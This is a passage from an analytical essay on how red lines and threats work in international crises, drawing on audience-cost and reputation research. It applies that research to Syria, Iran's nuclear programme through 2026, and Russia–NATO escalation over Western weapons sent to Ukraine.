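The US strike in April 2017 did not stop the chlorine attacks, which is a reason to doubt that a limited strike in 2013 would have ended chemical warfare in Syria. But Obama could have repeated the strike, and in 2013 Russian aircraft would not have been in the way. The disarmament agreement probably reduced the danger of mass sarin attacks more than a brief bombing would have, but did less to discourage chlorine attacks.

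### How a public threat is supposed to bind a leader

Critics of Obama also said that empty threats do harm in themselves. The harm might come from voters at home or from rivals abroad. Fearon examined the domestic side in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), and most later work on audience costs builds on that article.

He models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest won by whoever holds out longer. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or let the confrontation continue. The audience cost of backing down grows with time, because the leader has staked more in public. The military balance and other public facts have no further influence once the crisis begins, since both leaders considered them before entering it.

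Suppose two leaders want the same prize, and each would lose 6 in a war. On the first day, either could back down without an audience cost, but that cost then grows by 2 a week for the first leader and 1 a week for the second. After four weeks, the first leader would lose 8 by backing down and 6 by fighting, and so would rather fight. The second would lose only 4 by backing down. If the second leader understands that the first would fight, he or she backs down, and the leader with the more demanding public wins.

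The second leader may not understand it, because neither leader knows how much the other would lose in a war. A leader who would lose 20 in a war would need more than ten weeks to become locked in and has good reason to drop out early. Each week that a rival stays in therefore makes it less likely that the rival would lose that much, but learning this takes time. By the seventh week of the example, the first leader would lose 14 by retreating and the second would lose 7. Both now prefer war, although both would have preferred to concede at the start.

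Fearon concludes that democracies should signal more clearly than dictatorships, because their leaders answer to voters. Democracies should also make fewer limited probes, because a leader who makes one must be able to back away. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated audience costs by fitting a model to data on disputes. They found that raising one country's audience costs makes it start more disputes, since it can expect its opponents to back down. They estimate that larger audience costs would still mean more peace worldwide, because such costs also discourage a country's opponents from starting disputes.

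### What the experiments found

Audience costs are hard to study in real crises because, if they are high, leaders will avoid making threats they may not carry out, and voters will seldom have an empty threat to punish. Tomz avoided this problem in a survey published in 2007. He described an invasion to more than a thousand American adults and compared their reactions to a president who stayed out from the start and one who threatened to intervene but didn't. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. When asked why they disapproved, people tended to mention inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence.

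Trager points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz found no evidence that a show of force before any fighting raised the political penalty for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders signal by raising that penalty step by step. If presidents can't do this before a war, they can't signal in the way he describes.

Later researchers tested what people disapproved of. Tomz had compared an empty threat with no threat, so some of his respondents may have disliked the threat rather than the retreat. In 2016, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated the two by adding a president who threatened and then fought. They found that part of the apparent audience cost was a penalty for belligerence. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the audience cost shrank dramatically when the president explained that new information had made backing down prudent.

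### The objections from history

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that the survey results apply to real politics, because the survey scenario draws respondents' attention to the broken threat and news coverage may not. They looked for the mechanism in crises since 1945, choosing cases that should have favored the theory, and found hardly any evidence of it.

They give four reasons. Leaders avoid threats that leave no way out, and prefer to warn of unspecified "grave consequences". Voters care more about whether a policy is wise than about whether it matches an earlier speech. Voters who care about national honour do so whether or not the leader made a threat. And authoritarian rivals do not seem to think about democratic voters in the way the theory requires.

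The decisive evidence for audience costs would be a case in which the public opposed force, the leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished the leader for not following through. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of this. When audience costs did appear, the public was already hawkish, so it may have been punishing weakness rather than inconsistency. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

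Syria, which came after both studies, fits their argument well. The public already opposed a strike when Obama backed away from one. In mid-September 2013, the Pew Research Center found that 67 percent of Americans approved of his decision to delay the strike and pursue diplomacy. Albert Wolf, writing for the Modern War Institute, also concludes that the public largely approved. Obama got a concession in return for backing away, and he could not run for president again. The polls don't show whether he would have been more popular if he had never drawn the line, so they don't rule out a small loss of support.

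Wolf's own research includes a contrary case. In 2006 Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, vowed to fight until Hezbollah released two captured soldiers and disarmed. He achieved neither, and the Israeli public overwhelmingly disapproved of his performance. He stayed in office only by widening his coalition. But Olmert did go to war, and Israelis may have blamed him for fighting it badly.

Leaders' reluctance to draw red lines is perhaps better evidence that empty threats are damaging. In September 2012, a post on The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, discussed why Obama would not draw a clear line for Iran, as Israel wanted. It described six earlier American red lines that had lapsed without obvious harm to a president at home. If drawing one carried no risk, Obama could have pleased an ally and looked tough before an election. His refusal suggests he expected a broken threat to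 do damage somewhere, though possibly abroad.

### Whether rivals remember a retreat

Schelling thought that a retreat in one place would weaken American threats everywhere. The political scientists Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press have challenged this. Mercer argues that adversaries attribute a retreat to the circumstances of the crisis rather than the country's character, so they do not expect the country to retreat again. Press studied German leaders in the 1930s and American leaders in the Cold War, and found that they judged an opponent's threats by its power and its interests in the dispute at hand, not by whether it had backed down before.

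Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that these studies looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place. When a country retreats, its rivals learn that it cares little about the issue at stake. In the next crisis, they may say that its interests are weak without recalling how they came to think so. Reputation should also influence whether a crisis starts, which studies of decisions within crises will miss. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight for a colony. Once the invasion had begun, Argentine officials spoke only of how little Britain valued the islands.

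The study tested this using 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001. For each pair of countries in each year, it examined whether one started a dispute with the other. A country acquired a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and the effect faded to nothing over ten years. The study controlled for military power, distance, alliances, type of government and how often the country got into disputes.

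| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not yielding in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the rival to which the country yielded | About 60 percent higher |
| Yielded last year over territory, for new territorial challenges | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50 percent higher |

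The effect persisted after a change of leader. Yielding over something other than territory had a much smaller effect on later territorial challenges, one not clearly distinguishable from zero.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that past retreats don't matter, but they are correlations. A weakness that the controls miss, for example, could lead a country both to yield and to attract challengers later. The size of the added risk also depends on the base rate. If the yearly chance of a dispute between two countries were one in 1,000, doubling it would raise it to only two in 1,000.

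A sceptic writing in War on the Rocks grants that a country's record probably influences its adversaries, but denies that the United States has to intervene in one country to coerce another. That position is consistent with the statistics, which show that a country's record has less influence as the actors and issues change.

### Syria and later challenges elsewhere

Critics of Obama often connect his retreat with Russia's seizure of Crimea from Ukraine about six months later. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's findings give this only limited support. They found the clearest damage to reputation among countries that yielded outright, whereas the United States gained a large concession in 2013. They treat compromises as ambiguous because a country that backs down may also gain something. Crimea was also a territorial dispute, and they found that retreats over other matters had little measurable effect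 on disputes of that kind. Russia had its own reasons to act in early 2014, when protests had just driven out a friendly Ukrainian president. It had also sent troops into Georgia in 2008, four years before Obama set his red line in Syria.

Their findings apply more directly to Assad, who faced the same opponent over the same weapons. They would lead one to expect the many chlorine attacks after 2013. Even here the evidence is ambiguous, because the war lasted for years after Ghouta and Assad may have used chlorine only because he had lost most of his sarin.

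Records of foreign leaders discussing Syria before they decided on a challenge would be better evidence than the order of events. But if reputation works as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think, the leaders might not have mentioned Syria. They might have said only that the Americans did not care enough to fight, and historians would have to work out where that belief came from.

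## Red lines on Iran's nuclear capability, 2012–2026

Israel and the United States drew red lines over Iran's ability to make a nuclear weapon, whereas Obama's red line in Syria concerned the use of a weapon. Their leaders threatened force if Iran's nuclear programme passed a certain limit, which they set at different points over the years. Iran insisted that the programme was peaceful. In this case, Israel and the United States are the defenders and Iran is the challenger. The two defenders bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a wider war in February 2026, which was still unresolved in December.

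### A line on what a state can do

Unlike a chemical attack, which happens on a particular day, progress toward a bomb can continue gradually for as long as a state's centrifuges run. These fast-spinning machines enrich uranium, meaning they raise its share of U-235, the kind of atom that drives a nuclear explosion. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent U-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs normally use about 90 percent.

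Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb comes in the early stages. Natural uranium contains about 140 other uranium atoms for each atom of U-235. Enrichment to 3.67 percent leaves 26 of them, enrichment to 20 percent leaves 4, and enrichment to 60 percent leaves less than one. A state with a large stock of reactor fuel has therefore done much of the work of making bomb material, and it can truthfully say that it has made only reactor fuel.

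The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons forbids Iran from building nuclear weapons but allows it peaceful nuclear work under inspection. Iran says the treaty gives it a right to enrich uranium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly see what a government declares, so they could miss an undeclared centrifuge plant built inside a mountain.

A challenger that crosses a line on capability may become too dangerous to punish. The United States could still bomb Syria after the Ghouta attack, but a state that has just built a nuclear weapon might use it in reply. A defender therefore has to draw the line short of the bomb, when the challenger has done less to justify a war and may never intend to build a weapon.

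### Choosing where to draw it

In 2017 the political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller applied Altman's idea of gray areas to nuclear programmes and identified four weaknesses in red lines that allow a state to advance while limiting its punishment. A line is arbitrary if only the defender's choice separates it from a slightly higher one. It is imprecise if the two sides can argue over what counts as crossing it, and unverifiable if the defender can't tell whether the challenger has crossed it. It is incomplete if the challenger can reach what the defender fears without crossing it.

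A ban on all enrichment is less arbitrary than a numerical limit, but small centrifuge plants are hard to find, and a state could still make a bomb from plutonium. Inspectors can easily check a limit on the level of enrichment or the quantity of enriched uranium while they have access. But 5 percent is close to 6, so a challenger can go slightly over the limit and expect that nobody will start a war over the difference. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan asked Pakistan not to enrich beyond 5 percent. Pakistan exceeded that limit within a few years, and the United States, which wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, kept sending aid until 1990.

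Assembling a weapon is a more obvious place for a red line, but inspectors are unlikely to see it happen. A state can also make all the parts without assembling them, or dispute what counts as a weapon. Israel, for example, promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials in 1968 that a weapon nobody had tested or announced had not been introduced.

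A test explosion is the hardest of these steps to hide, though India called its first one, in 1974, peaceful. But a state can build nuclear weapons without crossing this line. South Africa built six without announcing a test, and Pakistan had the bomb for years before it tested one in 1998. By the time a state tests, it may also be able to retaliate against the defender. The earlier lines preserve the option of force, but they are easier to cross unseen or to defend as civilian work.

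Altman and Miller support the theory with historical cases. They caution that the violation of a flawed line doesn't prove that the flaw caused it, because the state might have crossed a perfect line too.

The United States and Israel disagreed about where to put Iran's red line. According to Hymans and Gratias (2013), in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, Obama sought to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon, while Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu sought to prevent a nuclear weapons capability. They argue that Netanyahu's view treats a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's measure of roughly enough for one bomb, as practically equivalent to having the bomb.

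### Netanyahu's line at the United Nations

On 27 September 2012 Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations General Assembly and drew a red line across it. He wanted to stop Iran before it had enough uranium enriched to about 20 percent to make one bomb after further enrichment. Analysts put that amount at around 240 kilograms of the gas fed into centrifuges. The drawing caused some confusion because its percentages, which showed progress towards a bomb, looked like enrichment levels.

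Two weeks later, Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, cited an estimate that Iran was as little as two to four months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. He argued that red lines would help diplomacy and prevent a war, and noted that Iran had advanced carefully despite its bluster.

Iran remained cautious. It kept enriching to 20 percent but turned part of the output into a solid oxide, which it said was for fuelling a research reactor in Tehran. Its stock of 20 percent enriched gas stayed below 200 kilograms until November 2013, when an interim agreement with six powers halted enrichment to that level. Iran could have turned the oxide back into gas, but that would have taken time and inspectors would probably have noticed.

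Iran seems to have avoided the line rather than tested it. If Iran had wanted to learn whether Israel would attack, it would have let the stock rise gradually past 240 kilograms. Instead it installed thousands more centrifuges, which the line did not cover and which shortened the time Iran would need to cross it. The line was incomplete in Altman and Miller's sense. Netanyahu could say that Iran had respected it, even though Iran was closer to a bomb than before. No public Iranian record shows whether fear of Israel prompted the conversions. Iran may have wanted the reactor fuel, or something to offer in the negotiations.

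### The limits of 2015

The agreement that Iran signed with the six powers in July 2015 replaced a threat with a list of limits. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to that level, and do no enrichment at its underground plant at Fordow. Inspectors had daily access to the main sites. The American government calculated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make the material for one bomb, up from two or three months. If Iran broke the limits, the UN's sanctions could return.

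Many of the numbers were arbitrary, but inspectors could check whether Iran kept to them, and Iran received sanctions relief for doing so. In 2016 it twice went slightly over the limit on heavy water, a material that some reactors use. This may have been a probe or carelessness. Iran shipped the excess abroad and faced no punishment.

In May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to break them one at a time, announcing each step beforehand and offering to reverse it in return for sanctions relief. CSIS's *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* interprets these steps as a search for leverage. Iran would have had little reason to announce them if it only wanted a bomb, so bargaining seems the better explanation for this period. But each step also gave Iran experience with better centrifuges,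 and it would keep that experience whatever happened in the talks.

### Sixty percent

On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel, and within a week it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms at that level, if enriched further, would be enough for one bomb.

| When the IAEA estimated the stock | Uranium enriched to 60 percent, in kilograms | Stock divided by 42 |
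|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 17.7 | 0.4 |
| November 2022 | 62.3 | 1.5 |
| Late October 2023 | 128.3 | 3.1 |
| Late October 2024 | 182.3 | 4.3 |
| May 2025 | 408.6 | 9.7 |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 | 10.5 |

By the second half of 2022, Iran had in substance crossed Netanyahu's 2012 red line, enough material for one bomb, but nobody attacked it for nearly three years afterward.

The American red line was vague at this time. Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* quotes President Biden's promise in June 2021 that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch". His envoy, Robert Malley, said the United States would not sit idly by if Iran came "too close for comfort". Neither statement included a number, so Iran could keep adding to its stock of enriched uranium without crossing any limit Washington had defined.

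Bargaining explains some of the changes in pace. The stock grew slowly in 2023, while Iran and the United States were exchanging prisoners and reaching informal understandings. It grew very quickly from December 2024, after the IAEA's board censured Iran. In early 2023 inspectors found particles of uranium enriched to 83.7 percent at Fordow, which Iran attributed to an unintended fluctuation. Sceptics could suspect that Iran was deliberately testing limits with an excuse ready, and the evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

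But Iran also had reason to want the capability for its own sake, because a government that could build a bomb within months might deter attackers without the penalties for having one. In *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), Noronha quotes an American intelligence finding from July 2024 that Iran had put itself in a better position to make a device, "if it chooses to do so". Noronha, writing for a group that favours a hard line on Iran, urged Washington to declare and enforce a red line. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, had already criticised the preference for tangible indicators of this kind. Kilogram counts measure a state's capability but are weak evidence of its leaders' intentions.

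### What triggered the strikes of June 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and demanded a new agreement, with a 60-day deadline. Talks began on 12 April. His officials eventually insisted that Iran stop all enrichment, and Iran refused. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Iran announced another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next morning. On 22 June American bombers and missiles hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

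Netanyahu said Iran had enough uranium for nine bombs and had taken steps to turn it into weapons. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a bomb. Trump pointed to his 60-day deadline, saying Israel had struck on day 61.

None of these clearly crossed a line that Israel or the United States had set in advance. The uranium stock had passed any likely limit long before. More recently, attacking Iran had become less dangerous. Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence in October 2024 and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, which could once have answered with thousands of rockets. The uranium stock was also growing by more than 30 kilograms a month. The growing threat and the good opportunity together explain the timing better than any single Iranian step.

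Iran fired missiles at Israel for 12 days and at an American base in Qatar, after giving warning. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

### Why attack a rival that has not yet built the weapon

Fearon asked in 1995 why two states would fight when a deal would spare both the losses of war, and Powell developed his analysis further in 2006. One answer is the commitment problem. A state that is gaining strength may offer generous terms today, but it can't bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger. Its rival may then prefer to launch a preventive attack while it still has the advantage. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to an attack that seems about to happen. American and Israeli officials have described the 2026 war as pre-emptive.

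Suppose two states divide something worth 100 in each of two years. A war would cost each side 20, and the winner would keep everything from then on. If they fight this year, the defender has an 80 percent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 to it. By next year the challenger will be much stronger, and the defender's chance will be only 30 percent. The defender would then accept as little as 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 rather than fight. Even if the challenger hands over the whole 100 this year, the defender can count on only 110 in total, so it attacks this year to get the 140 it expects from fighting.

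Both sides would have done better than by fighting if the defender had received 100 this year and 50 next year. The challenger would have kept 50, while war gives it 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20. But the defender knows that next year the challenger could give it as little as 10. Whether a deal is possible depends on how far the defender's chance of winning falls. If it were going to fall only to 70 percent, the defender could count on at least 50 next year. Waiting could then be worth as much as 150, and a deal would be possible. In this example the dividing point is a fall to 60 percent.

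The example assumes that a war ends the dispute, but bombing a nuclear programme may only delay it. Suppose a bomb would do the defender 40 units of harm a year for five years, while a strike would do it 30 units of harm and delay the bomb by one year. If the challenger is certain to build the bomb, the defender loses 200 by waiting and 190 by striking. If the chance is only even, it expects to lose 100 by waiting and 110 by striking. Striking is better only when the chance is above 75 percent, and this calculation leaves out the possibility that the attack itself persuades the challenger to build.

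American and Israeli leaders could disagree about whether to attack even with the same evidence about Iran's uranium. A government that thinks Iran will build a bomb, or would use one, will value even a short delay to the program, but the case for attacking is weaker if a government believes its own intelligence agencies' finding that Iran has not decided to build one.

An agreement can also solve the commitment problem by preventing the change in strength. The 2015 limits did roughly that, because they restricted Iran's future power instead of relying on a promise about how Iran would use it. They depended on inspection and on Iran believing that it would be left alone if it complied. After 2018 Iran had its own commitment problem, because if it gave up its uranium, nothing obliged the next American president, or the same one, to keep the bargain. Schelling's point about the threat "One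 more step and I shoot" applies here, since such a threat works only if the other side believes it will be safe if it stops.

### What the strikes achieved

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Israel also killed leading nuclear scientists. How long this would delay a bomb was disputed from the first week. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's spokesman said it was closer to two years.

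Reuters later reported the agencies' more settled view, which Ynet carried in *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Before June 2025, the agencies thought Iran could make the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards, they thought it would take about nine months to a year. That implies a delay of about six months, though the ranges allow for anything from three to nine.

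Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Rebuilding an industry of centrifuge plants could take years, while making one bomb from uranium already at 60 percent might need only a small hidden plant. These estimates also start from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, so they don't predict when it will have one. In mid-2026 Vice President JD Vance was still calling the programme "functionally destroyed", according to Iran Herald's *JD Vance dismisses Iran's peace talks denial*. He argued that Iran could no longer enrich uranium. The agencies' estimate gives more weight to the uranium Iran had already enriched.

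Nobody outside Iran could say where that uranium was. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo on 9 September. Later that month European governments restored UN sanctions, partly because Iran had not accounted for its stock, as Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* describes. Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement and declared it over on 20 November, according to an IAEA report published by Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site.

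The strikes therefore damaged the nuclear program they were meant to limit and also inspectors' ability to monitor it. Before June 2025, inspectors had visited Iran's nuclear sites almost daily. Since then, compliance with any new red line on the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile has been almost impossible to verify.

### The war of 2026

In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters. Trump threatened the government and sent the largest American force to the region since 2003. Indirect talks opened in Oman on 6 February. On 20 February Trump gave Iran about ten days. On 27 February Oman's foreign minister, the mediator, announced a breakthrough, saying Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium and to accept full verification. Israel and the United States attacked the next day and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

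Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, gave a different account of the talks. He said Iran had insisted on its right to enrich and boasted that its uranium could make 11 bombs. Diplomats who knew about the talks said the Americans had misunderstood what Iran was offering. If the mediator was right, a deal that limited Iran's capability was still possible, and the commitment problem can't by itself explain the attack. The attackers may have thought Iran would cheat, but they also had other aims, including a change of government.

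No public evidence shows that Iran had just taken a new nuclear step. Trump was enforcing a demand with a deadline, which is compellence, against a country that had lost much of its air defence and was in turmoil. This was still partly preventive, since Iran could be expected to rebuild.

This time the conflict escalated much further. Iran attacked Israel and American allies around the Gulf, and it blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. The two sides agreed a truce in April and, on 17 June, a memorandum to end the war, but fighting resumed on 8 July.

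The war barely changed Iran's nuclear timetable. Ynet reports that after two months of fighting, American agencies still estimated it at nine months to a year, partly because the United States had aimed mainly at conventional forces. The Ukrainian site LB.ua (2026) adds two judgements from the same Reuters report. Secretary of State Marco Rubio thought destroying Iran's air defences had reduced the nuclear threat by making its sites harder to protect. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, said Iran apparently still had all its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American weapons to reach.

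Force also did not seem to make Iran more willing to give way. In July, American analysts concluded that further strikes were unlikely to soften its position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

### A moving line and a missing stockpile

The American demand has moved as well. According to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), Netanyahu said in April that Vance had told him the United States wanted all enriched material out of Iran and no enrichment there, perhaps for decades. In October, Vance told Reuters that making 60 percent fuel was "a very basic threshold issue" and that Iran should do something meaningful about its enrichment capacity. DeCamp (2026), in *Vance Suggests US Would Accept Iran Reducing Uranium Enrichment*, read this as an offer to accept some enrichment,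 but according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026), he might only have been describing a first step. The American Interest's *Why "Red Lines" Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* had warned years earlier that shifting lines weaken the credibility of those who set them.

Trump has also repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a site near Natanz that raised new alarm in September, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). That same month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

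The agency reported on 13 November that it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that attacks had twice followed the agency's findings, and that Iran accuses its enemies of using inspectors' authority as cover. Iran also objected that an American reward of 20 million dollars for information about the programme might tempt inspectors to spy.

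The agency is most concerned about the enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked, and have never seen it. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material. Iran told the agency that talks about inspections could not resume while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again.

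The report also described regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran is believed to keep much of its highly enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) presumes that the agency fears Iran is moving some of it towards the new plant. Iran might be preparing to enrich the uranium further, but it could equally be protecting it from a ground raid, which American officials had considered in the spring. It could also be creating uncertainty about its intentions, which would strengthen its position in any talks. These explanations are hard to tell apart without inspectors.

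Politics in Washington has made another attack less likely for now. Republicans lost control of Congress in November, and Vance wrote that "The reason we lost is the war". American voters seem to have punished the president's party for using force, whereas an audience cost is a penalty for backing down from a threat. Trump still said he would bomb Iran again, but on 12 November he said the United States did not need a deal and reassigned Vance to domestic matters. The Arms Control Association expects him neither to pursue an agreement nor to escalate.

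By early December Vance was again working on Iran, meeting Qatari and Emirati officials at the White House to make sure both passed on the same American message, according to Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026). Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said his country was still ready for dialogue, although it had been attacked three times during earlier talks. Lebanon24, citing Axios, reported that no serious negotiations were under way. Iran wanted the United States to lift its sanctions and naval blockade first, and Trump had put off his next decision until the new year.

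## Russia and NATO test each other's limits, 2022–2026

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. That morning President Vladimir Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". The members of NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe, have since armed Ukraine but have not sent troops to fight there. Article 5 of NATO's treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but Ukraine is not a member.

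Russia and NATO have each been both defender and challenger. Western governments gave Ukraine weapons that Moscow had warned them not to send, and Russian drones, missiles and jets entered NATO members' airspace.

### Four steps past Moscow's warnings

| Weapon | Russian warning | Western step | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket artillery | Putin, 5 June 2022: if longer-range missiles arrived, Russia would hit targets it had so far spared | The United States announced HIMARS launchers on 1 June 2022, and Ukraine was using them by the end of the month | Hunted the launchers and went on bombing Ukraine |
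| Tanks | Vyacheslav Volodin, speaker of the lower house, 22 January 2023: offensive weapons would lead to a global catastrophe | Britain promised tanks on 14 January 2023, Germany and the United States on 25 January | Fired 55 missiles at Ukraine on 26 January, in a campaign that had begun in October |
| Fighter aircraft | Putin, March 2024: F-16s flying from airfields in other countries would make those airfields legitimate targets | The United States backed pilot training in May 2023, and Ukraine showed its first F-16s on 4 August 2024 | Attacked airfields in Ukraine but none in NATO countries |
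| Long-range strikes into Russia | Putin, 12 September 2024: permission for them would mean that NATO countries were at war with Russia | Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles into Russia on 19 November 2024 and British Storm Shadows the next day | Changed its nuclear doctrine and fired a new missile at the city of Dnipro |

Western governments set limits within each step. The first HIMARS rockets had a range of about 80 kilometres, and Ukraine promised not to fire them into Russia. ATACMS missiles, fired from the same launchers, can fly up to 300 kilometres. In September 2022 the Russian foreign ministry said that supplying longer-range missiles would cross a red line and make the United States a party to the conflict. Ukraine first used a shorter-range version of ATACMS in October 2023, and Putin called the delivery a mistake but said Russia could cope. The longer-range version followed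 in spring 2024. That May, President Biden let Ukraine fire some American weapons at Russian forces just across the border from Kharkiv, and in November he allowed ATACMS strikes deeper into Russia.

On 19 November 2024, the day of the first ATACMS strike, Putin signed the new nuclear doctrine, which he had outlined in September. The old text allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the Russian state. The new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both, which is how Moscow saw Ukraine's strikes. But the doctrine leaves Putin free to decide whether to respond.

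Two days later Russia fired the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at a factory in Dnipro. It notified the United States shortly before the launch. The missile carried no nuclear warhead and seems to have done less damage than many ordinary attacks, so the launch was an escalation in the kind of weapon used but hardly in the harm done. Putin said Russia was entitled to strike military sites in countries that let Ukraine use their weapons against it, but Russia did not strike any. Großwald's *Signal No. 67 · Third Oreshnik on Kyiv; Prague warns Baltic* (2026) counts a May 2026 strike on Kyiv as the missile's third operational launch.

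### Bluffs, or steps too small to answer

The simplest explanation is that Moscow was bluffing. It warned of catastrophe if the West sent Ukraine tanks, but did not attack NATO when the tanks arrived. Nor did it use a nuclear weapon when Ukrainian troops, with some Western vehicles, invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Putin's statement of 12 September 2024 is the hardest to defend as a sincere warning. He said that NATO countries would be at war with Russia if they let Ukraine strike Russian territory with long-range Western missiles. Ukraine later carried out such strikes, and Russia did not go to war with NATO.

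Another explanation is that Western governments moved slowly enough to keep each step below Russia's real limit. American officials later said they had seriously feared nuclear use in the autumn of 2022, when Russian lines in Ukraine were collapsing. If all the weapons in the table had arrived that autumn, the danger might have been much greater. By November 2024 Ukraine had been hitting Russian oil refineries and airfields with its own drones for months, so Western missiles added less to the threat Russia faced than they would have in 2022.

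The record can't settle whether faster Western moves would have led Russia to escalate, because nobody tried them. It does show that Russia's stated red lines were lower than its real one, if it had one. It doesn't show where that line was, and it offers little evidence of how Russia would have responded if Western governments had sent NATO troops to fight, which they did not do.

The warnings may also have partly worked by delaying Western weapons, even if Russia never meant to act on them. Ukraine fired its first ATACMS 13 months after the Russian foreign ministry's warning and first fired them into Russia 26 months after it. Russia used the time to move aircraft and depots out of range. But Western governments had other reasons to wait, including small stocks and long training, so the warnings may explain only part of the delay.

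*When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers, 2022), written shortly before the invasion, is about American threats, but one of its points fits Moscow's position. It argues that sanctions on Russia should be as large as possible if it invaded and as small as possible if it did not, so that it would have a reason to hold back. Russia could give the West little such reason. It was already bombing Ukrainian cities and power stations, so there was little more it could do short of using nuclear weapons or attacking NATO, and little it could withhold in return for Western restraint.

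Russia may have responded to Western help for Ukraine with covert acts that, like the help itself, were too small to start a war. In July 2024, incendiary parcels caught fire at cargo depots in Leipzig and Birmingham. Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence, and Moscow denied involvement.

### Salami tactics as a repeated game

The phrase "salami tactics" comes from Hungary, where the communist leader Mátyás Rákosi is said to have boasted of slicing away his rivals one by one in the 1940s. Schelling illustrated the method with a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, until he is swimming and his parents wonder how it happened.

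Unlike in the earlier example of a territory cut into five slices, the defender in a real rivalry rarely knows how many steps are coming. Suppose its rival takes one step a year, and the defender loses 2 each time. Fighting would prevent that year's step and all later ones, but the defender would lose 12. It weights each year's losses at 90 percent of the previous year's. If the steps are certain to continue forever, it would lose 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 by never fighting. Because this is more than 12, the defender should fight over the first step, even though it would lose only 2 from that step alone.

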